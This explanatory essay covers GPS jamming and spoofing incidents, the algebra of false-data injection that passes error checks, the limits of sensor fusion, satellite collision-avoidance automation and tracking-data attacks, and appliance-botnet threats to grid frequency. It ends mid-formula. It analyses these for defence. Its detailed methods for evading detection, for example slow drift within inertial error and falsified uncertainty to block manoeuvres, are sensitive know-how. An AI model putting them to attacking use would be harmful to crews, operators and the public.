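Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, the tanker *Front Eagle*, carrying about two million barrels of crude oil, turned sharply to the right in the Gulf of Oman and hit the tanker *Adalynn*. Both caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports active GPS interference in the area, and Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* traces false positions in the tanker's broadcasts earlier in its voyage. Inside GNSS leaves open whether interference was a primary cause, because tired or inexpert crews also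 break the rules of navigation at night. Published AIS plots show both ships turning towards each other, but AIS takes its positions from GPS, so the plots may also be wrong. Faragher goes beyond this evidence when he attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, at a total cost of close to $100 million.

Interference on a far larger scale began on 28 February 2026, with the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation that day, some of which appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 interference events on 655 vessels by 3 March. Armed forces use jamming and spoofing to keep drones away, which Faragher calls an "easy, straightforward shield", and the merchant ships were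 not the targets. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz slowed and then almost stopped, but attacks on ships and the loss of insurance cover also contributed.

Before dawn on 14 May 2026, a medical plane crashed in the mountains near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing four people. Federal investigators confirmed in their preliminary report that the U.S. military was jamming signals in the area, and said this may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2026). The pilots had received a warning about the jamming, according to Newswav's *GPS went dark before deadly crash sparks new questions*, and the investigators will not determine the cause until their final report in 2027.

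In *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*, from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, Humphreys offers a likely reason for the jamming. Some tests at White Sands involve spoofing, and the Army surrounds them with jammers to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft. This "cover jamming" is based on the assumption that pilots cope better with no position than with a false one. That is probably right as a rule, but losing position can still be dangerous for a crew approaching mountains in the dark.

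On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS failures. One container ship's AIS record showed it moving at more than 100 knots. Testing was again suspected, and harbour committee minutes quoted in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) name a GPS test as the likely cause. The weather was clear, and every affected ship reached port safely.

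### How often it happens

Raymaker and colleagues looked for spoofing in the AIS records of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flagged reports more than 5 km from the prediction, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. The researchers then kept only places where several ships showed these anomalies together, because a single ship may have a broken transponder or a captain who is hiding its location.

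They found 31 zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing, and 13 of the 31 matched incidents that others had documented. The strict test for a sustained anomaly identified 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes. For two of the more surprising zones, the number of ships affected depends heavily on the test. In its peak month, the Canary Islands zone affected 7 ships under the strict criteria and 403 under the loose ones. The corresponding figures for the Gulf of Mexico zone were 13 and 1,196.

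The researchers describe their results as a lower bound, because the method misses shifts of less than 5 km, short episodes and attacks on a single ship. It would have missed the 2013 attack on the yacht. A global map of crude spoofing doesn't show how common careful spoofing is.

For aircraft, IATA publishes a rate of GPS signal losses recorded by aircraft of participating airlines:

| Year | Losses per 1,000 flights |
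|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate doubled in four years, though nearly all of the increase came before 2025. These figures count losses of signal, so they do not measure spoofing, and IATA is still developing a way to record it. They can also include accidental interference. *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers' Perspective* (Murphy, 2026), a presentation by a Boeing engineer, lists faulty transmitters among the causes of such interference.

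Crews' reports have risen faster. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* puts the increase since 2023 at 67% for reported jamming and 193% for reported spoofing. Some of the increase may come from pilots learning to recognise and report interference. Benoit Figuet of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, whose company tracks interference, told Hunt that it affects around 900 flights a day. At 2025 traffic levels, that is fewer than one flight in a hundred, well below the rate that IATA's table might suggest, so the two counts evidently measure different things.

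Airliners have coped so far. They have other ways to find their position, and the overall accident rate fell slightly in 2025, to 1.32 per million flights. But in IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, a significant number of receivers took more than 30 minutes to work properly again after interference.

### A false position that passes the error check

A receiver with signals from eight satellites has eight equations for four unknowns, so it can raise an alarm if the signals are inconsistent. This check detects a faulty satellite but not a spoofer who imitates all eight signals as they would arrive at a single false position, because those signals are consistent with each other.

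Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter gave the general form of this problem in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). They wrote about electricity networks, but the algebra applies to any system that combines more measurements than it strictly needs. Suppose that

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of measurements, x is the true state (here, the position), H is a table of numbers that converts a state into the readings it should produce, and e is the ordinary error in the sensors. A standard estimator chooses the state that fits the readings best, which is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. It then checks the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. A large residual raises an alarm.

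Now an attacker adds false data of the form a = Hc, where c is the shift in position that he wants. Two lines show the result:

new estimate = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual stays the same. Lowering the alarm threshold does not help, because the false readings pass any threshold that the true readings pass. The attacker must know H and alter every measurement that the shift would change. For satellite signals, anyone can look up H in published specifications, and one transmitter can alter all the necessary measurements.

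### Three sources and two that agree on a lie

A ship at kilometre 10 of a channel might have three independent ways to measure its position: a satellite receiver, a radar that measures the distance to a known buoy, and an inertial system that tracks the ship's movements. Each reading can be off by up to 100 metres. The system averages the three readings and then calculates how far each one is from the average.

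| Case | Satellite, radar, inertial (km) | Average | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 |
| One false | 13.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.0 | 2.0, −0.9, −1.1 |
| Two false and in agreement | 13.0, 13.1, 9.9 | 12.0 | 1.0, 1.1, −2.1 |
| All three shifted together | 13.0, 13.1, 12.9 | 13.0 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 |

When only the satellite receiver is false, it stands out, and the system can discard it and continue with the other two sources. The last row shows the attack that Liu, Ning and Reiter described, and its distances from the average match those of the honest case.

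When two false sources agree, the check still detects a conflict but identifies the wrong source as faulty. The inertial reading is the only one that has not been falsified, yet it lies furthest from the average. A system that discards the outlier will then place the ship at about kilometre 13, where the two false sources closely agree.

Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi proved in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014) that if an attacker controls half or more of the sensors, no method can guarantee recovery of the true state, however much computing power it has. A system with three sensors can therefore tolerate false readings from one, and a system with five can tolerate them from two. If two of four sensors report kilometre 10 and the other two report kilometre 13, the system can't tell from the readings which pair is correct.

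The limit is a best case, and real systems often tolerate fewer false sensors. To tolerate q false sensors, a system must still be able to determine its state after any 2q sensors are removed. If only one of the three instruments could measure distance along the channel, a false reading from it would be enough to mislead the ship, and adding instruments that can't measure that distance wouldn't help. The proof also assumes that sensors have no random error, but real sensors do, which makes small falsifications harder to detect.

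The sensors must also fail independently. Three GPS receivers on one mast pick up the same false broadcast, so they count as one source against a spoofer. Hunt describes how one false signal in an aircraft can spread to the clocks, the weather radar and the terrain warning system. A pilot may then see several instruments agree because they all depend on the same receiver.

### Signed messages and antennas that sense direction

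Galileo has begun to sign its navigation messages. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication became operational in July 2025 and is free to use with receivers that support it. Each satellite broadcasts a short tag for its message and releases the key later. The receiver stores the message and checks it once the key arrives. A forger cannot produce a valid tag in time because the key is still secret when the message goes out.

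The signature covers the contents of the message, such as the satellite's orbit and clock, but the receiver's position also depends on when the signal arrives. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with slightly different delays, so that the receiver miscalculates its distances from the satellites even though the signatures are valid. The receiver also needs the approximate time from another source, or it might accept an old message whose key is already public. Signing doesn't prevent jamming or protect older receivers that don't check signatures. Replacing those receivers will be slow in aviation, where Humphreys complains that certification is onerous and leaves aircraft heavily dependent on a single GPS frequency.

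A receiver with several antennas can detect spoofing from the direction of the signals, because one spoofer's signals all come from the same point, while real satellites are spread across the sky. Such antennas cost more, and an attacker could respond with several transmitters, though arranging them around a moving ship would be much harder than driving one truck to the coast. Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a ground transmitter 10 to 100 metres high can reach ships 26 to 64 km away.

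### Inertial and visual navigation

An inertial system measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to track its own movement. It receives nothing by radio, so nobody can jam or spoof it from outside. Its weakness is drift. A small constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of roughly

½ × b × time²

over short periods. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the position is off by about 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten. An inertial system can expose a sudden jump of 6 km at once. An attacker who moves the false position by less than 180 metres in ten minutes can stay within what drift would explain.

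Many vehicles also use satellite positions to correct drift in the inertial system, which can make comparing the two unreliable. If an attacker shifts the satellite position slowly enough, each correction carries a little of the error into the inertial system, until both give the same wrong position. The builder can prevent this by keeping one inertial track uncorrected, though that track will be less accurate.

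Visual navigation compares a camera image of the ground with stored maps or photographs, and a ship's radar can similarly match a coastline to a chart. Neither method drifts over time, and false navigation signals don't affect them. Both need recognisable features, which a drone over open water cannot see, and cameras also need light and clear air. Attackers can also fool cameras, for example with printed signs.

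IATA advises crews to compare their position with ground radio beacons, inertial systems, visual references and air traffic control. Because these methods fail under different conditions, combining them helps more than adding another satellite receiver. A controller's radar is a good independent source because it measures the aircraft's position from outside, but a controller who relies on the position the aircraft broadcasts will repeat any error in it.

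Once a crew or autopilot detects a disagreement between sensors, it must also decide what to do next. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) argues that detection alone is not enough to decide how a system should act when failures can injure people. A ship whose position is in doubt can slow down before it reaches a shoal. A drone's usual fallback of flying home is a bad choice, because it would steer by the false position. Even hovering can be unsafe. The 2012 drone descended while trying to hold its height, because its false position showed it rising. A pressure altimeter or a downward distance sensor could have shown that it was not.

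### When a look out of the window helps

A remote supervisor who follows a drone on a map has the same problem as the building manager whose screen repeats what the sensors report. In Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi's terms, she is not an additional sensor, so her agreement does not make the position more likely to be true. The attack on the yacht worked because the officers were attentive and corrected an error that the attacker had invented. The safety pilot in 2012 could save the drone because he was watching the drone itself.

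A near miss on the Great Barrier Reef shows the same difference, though no attacker was involved. One of the three GPS units on the cargo ship *Rosco Poplar* began giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna, and every navigation display showed them. According to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, the ship came within 200 metres of Bond Reef, instead of the usual distance of about 1,500 metres. The pilot then noticed that a sector light, which shows different colours in different directions, appeared red. An electronic alert followed, and the pilot turned the ship away.

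On shore, the vessel traffic service operator had also seen a grounding alert. ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* describes how the operator judged the unusual-looking alert to be an error, so the ship received no timely warning. The operator had to interpret strange data on a screen, while the colour of the light depended only on the ship's actual position.

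The pilot had three GPS units, a chart display and radars, but the decisive evidence came from a lamp. The lamp was useful because it was in a known place, the night or haze did not hide it, and the pilot knew what red meant. Time also mattered, because a ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres a minute and would cross the usual 1,500-metre margin in about four minutes. A large ship takes part of that time to respond to the helm.

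Many places offer no such evidence. A lookout cannot see a submerged shoal, though an echo sounder can measure the depth for comparison with the chart. On the open ocean there may be nothing to look at, and the crew of the *Front Eagle* could see only moving lights on a dark sea. A drone's supervisor in another city can check its position by sight only if the drone sends camera pictures and she knows the ground well enough to recognise it.

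Repeated false alarms make even a good human check less reliable. Spoofed positions have set off "pull up" terrain warnings in aircraft flying at a safe height. Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told Hunt that such warnings were becoming normal and that he feared pilots would lose trust in them. Some crews switch off the terrain alarm. An attacker, or a military unit that never meant to affect airliners, can thus lead crews to ignore or switch off an alarm they would need if they later approached a mountain in cloud.

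## Satellites that avoid collisions without an operator

On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) moved Aeolus, a satellite that measured the Earth's winds, out of the way of Starlink 44, one of the first 60 satellites in SpaceX's internet constellation. The two operators had to judge the risk of a collision from the US Air Force's tracking data, and they discussed it by email until ESA's messages stopped reaching the person on duty at SpaceX.

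### Aeolus and Starlink 44

The Air Force data first suggested a close approach about a week beforehand, according to ESA (2019). ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and SpaceX answered within a day that it had no plan to move. On Thursday evening the chance of collision passed 1 in 10,000, the level at which ESA acts, and its engineers prepared a manoeuvre to raise Aeolus by 350 metres. By Sunday the chance had reached about 1 in 1,000, so they sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter.

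SpaceX had last exchanged emails with ESA when the chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000. In a statement in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, the company said a bug in its on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the later messages.

The silence did less harm than it might have, because ESA knew that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. "Only one needs to take action," Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said in Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email*. An unannounced maneuver by Starlink 44 would have been more dangerous than staying on course. A satellite cannot stop and wait as a robotaxi does, so its nearest equivalent to a fallback is to keep to its announced path and let others steer around it.

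### More warnings than people can handle

ESA's staff spent five days on this one encounter. In 2019 about 90% of the agency's avoidance manoeuvres were for debris, which requires no negotiation. Satellites in low orbit also pass over any one ground station for only a few minutes at a time, so an operator with few stations may have to wait for the next pass to send a command.

SpaceX has less of that problem. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) notes that laser links now often keep every satellite in a constellation in almost continuous contact with the ground, and says that large operators automate mainly to limit how many staff a fleet needs. The manoeuvre counts in SpaceX's half-yearly reports to the US Federal Communications Commission show why staffing is a concern.

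| Six months to the end of | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

In the latest of these reports, dated 1 July, SpaceX (2026) gives an average of 36 manoeuvres a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. The fleet made about 1,140 a day, or one every 76 seconds. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each manoeuvre, that would take about 570 hours of work a day.

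As de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, the counts are hard to compare because the fleet grew and SpaceX lowered the collision risk at which its satellites move. The fourfold rise in the table over 18 months therefore does not show that orbit became four times as dangerous. Starlink satellites now move when the chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 that ESA and most other operators use. Many of the 207,152 manoeuvres were probably for risks that ESA would only have monitored.

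### From a radar track to a thruster burn

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes how Starlink's avoidance system worked in 2023. Each satellite estimates its own position, and SpaceX's ground system forecasts its path and uploads the forecast to Space-Track, a US website for sharing orbital data. Every eight hours, the US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron compares the forecast with its catalogue of tracked objects. The squadron's software moves a large imaginary volume along the satellite's path and sends SpaceX a message about every object that enters the volume. The message gives both objects' expected positions and velocities at their closest approach, with the uncertainty in each.

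The volume is deliberately large so that it also includes objects that would matter only if the satellite changed course. Together, the messages therefore describe the satellite's whole neighbourhood. SpaceX passes them to the satellite, which makes the decision.

About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and looks 48 hours ahead. If the satellite is about to drift out of its assigned slot, the software plans a small correction. It then calculates the collision risk along the new path and, if the risk is too high, revises the plan until it finds a safe one. Within the last 12 hours before a manoeuvre, only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change the plan. The satellite sends the final plan to the ground when it can, and the burn usually follows within about five hours.

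People set the threshold for a burn beforehand, and the software applies it without anyone approving each burn. A burn sometimes creates a new close approach beyond the period the software checks, and the designers accept that the satellite will then have to move again.

### A worked collision probability

The probability depends on how close the two objects should pass and on how uncertain that forecast is. Let r be the radii of the two objects added together, d the predicted miss distance and s the uncertainty in position, assumed equal in both directions across the line of approach. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance per square metre of a direct hit is exp(−d²/2s²) / (2πs²). Multiplying this by πr², the area within which the objects would touch, gives

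P = (r²/2s²) exp(−d²/2s²)

This simplified formula works when r is much smaller than s. The table uses r = 10 metres and s = 100 metres.

| Predicted miss distance | Chance of collision | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | SpaceX's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.005, or 1 in 200 | Move | Move |
| 250 m | 2 in 10,000 | Move | Move |
| 400 m | 2 in a million | Stay | Move |
| 500 m | 2 in 100 million | Stay | Stay |

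A false shift of 500 metres in the other object's predicted position can therefore cause or prevent a manoeuvre. SpaceX also applies a minimum distance, so a real Starlink satellite might move even in the last case, and an attacker would then need a larger shift to prevent the manoeuvre.

An attacker can reliably make a satellite waste fuel by triggering a false alarm, but hiding a real approach gives at most a 1 in 200 chance of a crash, because the attacker doesn't know the exact positions either.

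An attacker could also falsify the uncertainty without changing the position. At a predicted miss of 300 metres, the collision probability in the example is about 6 in 100,000, and a Starlink satellite would move. If the attacker changes the stated uncertainty from 100 metres to 50, the probability falls to about 3 in 10 billion, and the probability test no longer triggers a burn. SpaceX says some operators already publish uncertainties that are too small, apparently because of poor forecasting. Others have submitted paths that would take a satellite in a stable circular orbit down into the atmosphere.

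### False and missing tracking data

In *The Cyber-ASAT* (ASAT means anti-satellite weapon), Pavur and Martinovic simulated an attack on tracking data. *EphemeriShield* (2021) explains that an attacker would do better to falsify the orbit of a piece of debris, because operators usually know where their own satellites are. The resulting false alarms could use up a satellite's fuel or interrupt its service. They could also trick several operators into manoeuvres that endanger someone else's satellite.

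Much of this information still travels in a format from the 1970s called two-line elements, and an operator often gets it from a single organisation. *Sanctuary lost* (2021) warns that an attacker positioned between that organisation and the operator could change the data or delete a collision alert. Ground stations use the same format to point their antennas. Most cannot check whether the orbit they receive is physically possible, according to Chen's *TLE Data Deception Attacks Against Satellite Ground Stations* (2026).

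These works describe simulations, proofs of concept and possible attacks. No real attack on a satellite through false tracking data appears to be publicly known. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an operator whose satellites make more than a thousand burns a day might not notice an unnecessary one.

Accidental failures show how much the satellites depend on outside data. SpaceX counted 22 events in the six months to May 2026 in which a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. Twelve followed inconsistent radar tracking. Five involved newly launched payloads that had entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening, and two resulted from other operators' inaccurate or missing forecasts. In the remaining three, Space-Track was briefly out of service and the warning arrived too late. An attacker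 who delayed a warning would have the same effect. SpaceX, which compiled the count itself, attributes none of the 22 events to its own software or thrusters.

Other satellites' unannounced manoeuvres leave even less time. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* (2026) summarises a note that SpaceX published on 6 October. A year earlier, a Starlink satellite had been due to pass another satellite at about 9 km, but the other satellite changed course four and a half hours before the encounter, and the predicted distance fell to 57 metres. SpaceX detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to pass at 1 km. In August 2026, another Starlink satellite received its updated warning only 30 minutes before an encounter, too late to use its thrusters. It turned edge-on to the approaching satellite to present the smallest possible target,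 and the two passed 134 metres apart.

SpaceX says only about half of the roughly 650 manoeuvring satellites that Starlink encountered in 2026 shared their planned paths. The company has an interest in blaming other operators and wants regulators to impose the same reporting duties on them that it has. Still, its complaint matches the account by Hejduk and colleagues, several of whom work for NASA.

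Independent tracking would help with both false and missing data. The 19th Space Defense Squadron already checks an operator's forecast and its own radar-based orbit separately. If they differ, someone has made a mistake or lied. SpaceX now has a second source of tracking data in Stargaze, a system that uses more than 31,000 star sensors aboard its satellites to watch nearby objects. A small operator that replaced the military data with SpaceX's free service would still depend on a single supplier.

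### Attackers who send the commands

An attacker who can command a satellite directly does not need to feed it false data about its surroundings. *Space Odyssey* (2023), by Johannes Willbold and co-authors, examined the firmware (built-in software) of three real satellites and found serious security flaws in all of them. It also surveyed satellite developers and concluded that many satellites lack proper access protection. Designers had long assumed that outsiders could not get the equipment needed to communicate with a spacecraft, but that assumption is no longer safe. Three satellites are a small sample, and the results are weak evidence about the security of a large commercial fleet such as Starlink.

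Authenticating commands would stop an outsider with an antenna from controlling a satellite, but it would do less against an intruder in the operator's own network, as the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT service showed in February 2022. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers misused management commands to disable customers' satellite modems. The modems accepted the commands because they came from the network that normally managed them. The attack also cut the remote monitoring of wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept running under their own controllers. *KASAT CYBER ATTACK Final Report* (2023) calls the attack "a good illustration of the current state of cybersecurity in the commercial space sector". Limiting each login to changing a few hundred modems an hour would have given Viasat's staff time to notice.

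The same rule would suit a fleet's collision software, since a single bad update could disable avoidance on thousands of satellites. FODNews (2026) reports a model that estimates the time to a major collision if every spacecraft in low orbit lost the ability to manoeuvre at once. The expected time was 2.5 days as of May 2026, down from 164 days in January 2018. A failure in one fleet would be less severe because other satellites could still manoeuvre, but Starlink makes up about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Digi24's *SpaceX critică operatorii care lansează sateliți, dar nu le dezvăluie traiectoria*. Its engineers might have only days to repair a fleet-wide fault.

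Signed commands also do not stop a threat already on board. *Silent Subversion* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a component compromised in the supply chain disables a genuine sensor and sends false readings in its place. The readings have the correct format, so the spacecraft's software accepts them. False data about where the satellite is pointing could keep it from holding its orientation, and false readings could also hide a damaging manoeuvre from its operators.

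### When both satellites can dodge

Debris is easy for an automated satellite to avoid because its path is usually predictable. But two automated satellites trying to avoid each other may each move into the other's new path. Hejduk and colleagues write that the standard process cannot resolve this conflict. Newman and Hejduk advise operators to allow 16 hours for sharing a planned manoeuvre, in case it misses one of the screenings, which run every eight hours. A Starlink satellite typically acts within five hours of finalising its plan, so another automated fleet could not learn of the plan in time.

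NASA and SpaceX avoid the problem by agreement. SpaceX's satellites make all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA announces its own movements at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. With some other operators, SpaceX divides responsibility by time. A satellite passing through Starlink's orbits has the first chance to move, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter, so a Starlink satellite can still move if the other one fails to.

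Such agreements become harder to manage as more automated fleets arrive. NASA's Starling, a group of four satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, flies close enough to Starlink to be a test case. NASA, SpaceX and their partners built a ground system that compares a new plan with the other participants' plans in less than a minute. When the system finds a risky close approach, it alerts both operators on a shared board, where each can claim or refuse responsibility for moving.

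The partners first considered a stricter rule, under which the system would reject any new plan that conflicted with one it had already accepted. This would have put the burden on whoever updated last, so operators could have gained by updating rarely, leaving everyone with older data. A central authority would also have needed private details of each fleet, and the partners doubted that all countries would submit to one. The voluntary board is easier to accept, but it does not force any operator to move.

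The board also needs strong authentication. If an attacker forged a claim from each satellite that it would take responsibility for moving, both would hold their course, each expecting the other to move. NASA and SpaceX had tested the prototype by 2024, and NASA intended to apply the lessons to TraCSS, the US government's new traffic coordination system. TraCSS covered more than 11,345 satellites by August 2026, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026).

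### What a satellite may decide alone

The systems that Hejduk and colleagues describe on Starlink and Starling are in orbit, but they work by calculating paths and comparing risks with a fixed threshold. They describe no learned model, so engineers can still inspect the rule that triggers a burn.

After the Aeolus encounter, ESA said it was preparing to use AI to speed up the whole process from first warning to manoeuvre, and to send the commands automatically. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical early-warning satellite that must evade an approaching spacecraft or use defensive countermeasures within seconds. The article cites the "massive light-time delay" to the ground, but a radio signal from geosynchronous orbit, some 36,000 km up, takes only about an eighth of a second to arrive. People take longer than that to decide,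 but this is a weaker reason to let a satellite use countermeasures without them.

Mediasat reports a proposal to separate three functions: assessing the situation, choosing a response and having the authority to carry it out. Software could then make small, reversible corrections within limits people had approved in advance. A large change of orbit, or a move near a protected zone, would need stricter conditions and coordination with other operators. NASA and SpaceX planned a similar division for their experiment with Starling. They would test the automated system on encounters below the usual danger level while people with kill switches watched, and staff would handle any serious encounter by hand.

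A daily limit on fuel use would also restrict the damage from a series of false alarms. The satellite would need a reserve for real emergencies, because an operator with few ground stations might be out of contact when the satellite reached the limit.

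## Connected appliances and the power grid

A power grid may have only two or three seconds to respond when demand suddenly exceeds supply. Control-room operators can't act that quickly, so power companies leave the first response to automatic devices. Those devices may now face a new kind of disturbance, because someone who takes over enough household appliances can switch them all on at once.

### What frequency measures

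Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so generators must produce about as much at each moment as customers use. Most large generators contain heavy rotors that turn in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current. The standard is 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers suddenly use more power than the generators supply, the extra energy comes from the motion of the rotors, which slow down. The rotors speed up when demand drops, so the frequency shows directly whether supply matches demand.

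How quickly it changes depends on the energy stored in the rotors. Engineers express this as the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the generators' full output. The rate of change is

f × (imbalance as a share of capacity) / 2H

where f is the normal frequency. The 2 is there because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy.

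If demand on a 60 Hz grid suddenly rises by 3% of capacity and the inertia constant H is 4 seconds, frequency falls by 60 × 0.03 / 8, or about 0.23 Hz a second. If nothing responds, it drops 0.7 Hz, to 59.3 Hz, in about three seconds. With half the inertia, this would take about 1.6 seconds. Inertia falls as wind and solar farms supply more of the power, so an attack that fails on one day might succeed on another.

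Generators respond within seconds, as their controllers feed more steam, water or fuel to the turbines. Within minutes, the operator brings in reserves. If that is not enough, protection relays automatically disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses a set limit. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) uses the following relay settings, which reflect the rules in Texas.

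| Frequency | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 61.8 Hz or above | Generators disconnect at once |
| 61.6 Hz | Generators disconnect after 30 seconds |
| 60.6 Hz | Generators disconnect after 9 minutes |
| 59.4 Hz | Generators disconnect after 9 minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | 5% of demand disconnects at once |
| 58.9 Hz | Disconnected demand rises to 15% |
| 58.4 Hz | Generators disconnect after 30 seconds |
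| 58.3 Hz | Disconnected demand rises to 25% |
| 58.0 Hz | Generators disconnect after 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | Generators disconnect at once |

Generators disconnect to avoid permanent damage, but each disconnection makes a power shortage worse. The relays therefore cut off blocks of customers before this happens, which engineers call load shedding. Planners choose the blocks in advance and exclude hospitals and other critical users.

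### The BlackIoT simulations

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) asked what an attacker could do with a botnet (a group of hijacked devices) made up of high-power appliances. They assumed that an air conditioner draws 1 kilowatt and an electric water heater draws 5. They estimated that smart thermostats in North American homes in 2018 could control 35,000 megawatts of air conditioning, equal to 7% of peak winter demand in the United States.

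The attacker doesn't need access to the grid's own computers or detailed knowledge of how the grid works. Many operators publish live demand figures and the mix of generators online, which helps the attacker time the attack. The attacker can repeat a failed attack the next day, and the owner of a hijacked thermostat would probably mistake the change for ordinary temperature control.

The researchers had no realistic large grid for testing frequency, so they used a standard model with nine junctions and 315 megawatts of demand. To test for overloaded power lines, they used detailed models of the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. The table gives the size of each attack as a number of air conditioners.

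| Attack | Model | Air conditioners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on together, raising demand by about 30% | Nine junctions | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Switch off together, cutting demand by about 20% | Nine junctions | 60,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Switch on while operators restart the grid after a blackout | Nine junctions | 30,000–60,000 | The restart fails |
| Raise demand by 1% | Poland, 2008 | 210,000 | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power |
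| Raise demand in some places and lower it in others | Poland, 2008 | 80,000 | 77 lines fail and 85% of demand loses power |
| Raise demand by 5% at peak time | Poland, 2004 | 1 million | Generating costs rise by up to 20% |

In the first two attacks, the simulated grid shut down within ten seconds. The attacks on power lines take minutes or hours. Electricity spreads across a grid according to physical laws, so an operator cannot simply choose its route. When extra demand overloads a line and the line disconnects, its power moves to other lines and may overload them too.

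The 1% attack that blacked out most of the 2008 model of Poland's grid disabled only one line in the 2004 model, and nobody lost power. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the 2008 grid was more vulnerable because more of its lines were already heavily loaded.

The paper also acknowledges that air conditioners are poorly suited to the first attack because they take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which gives the generators' controllers time to respond. Water heaters draw full power immediately, and 18,000 of them would be enough to attack the nine-junction model, but they would all have to be within that one grid. The Mirai botnet had about 600,000 devices, but they were spread around the world.

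### The reply and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues repeated the attacks with the grid's protections included. Their main model represented a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 junctions. The grid's operator did not allow them to name it. They assumed that the attacker could switch the appliances instantly and that the appliances were spread evenly across the grid.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners | Response of the grid |
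|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 822,000 | Frequency settles at about 59.9 Hz and no relay acts |
| 10% rise | 8.2 million | Relays disconnect 5% of demand after about 2.5 seconds |
| 30% rise | 24 million | Relays disconnect 25% of demand, and regions of the grid run at different frequencies |
| 30% fall | 24 million | Generators supplying 25% of the power disconnect, and frequency returns to near 60 Hz |

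None of these attacks caused a general blackout.

Load shedding accounts for much of the difference in the frequency results. Huang and colleagues showed this on the same nine-junction model that Soltan and colleagues had used. When demand rose by 15% without load shedding, all the generators disconnected. With load shedding, the relays cut 15% of demand in two steps, every generator stayed on, and no line remained overloaded. This is strong evidence that *BlackIoT* overstated the danger from a sudden rise in demand. Soltan and colleagues had warned that their cascades might show only the worst case, because they had not fully included such controls.

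The disagreement over power lines is harder to settle. In the *BlackIoT* simulations, a line disconnected as soon as it carried more than its rated capacity. Huang and colleagues object that an overloaded line heats up and sags but can usually keep working for a while. They calculated the delay in seconds as

0.05 × 0.14 / ((current / threshold)^0.02 − 1)

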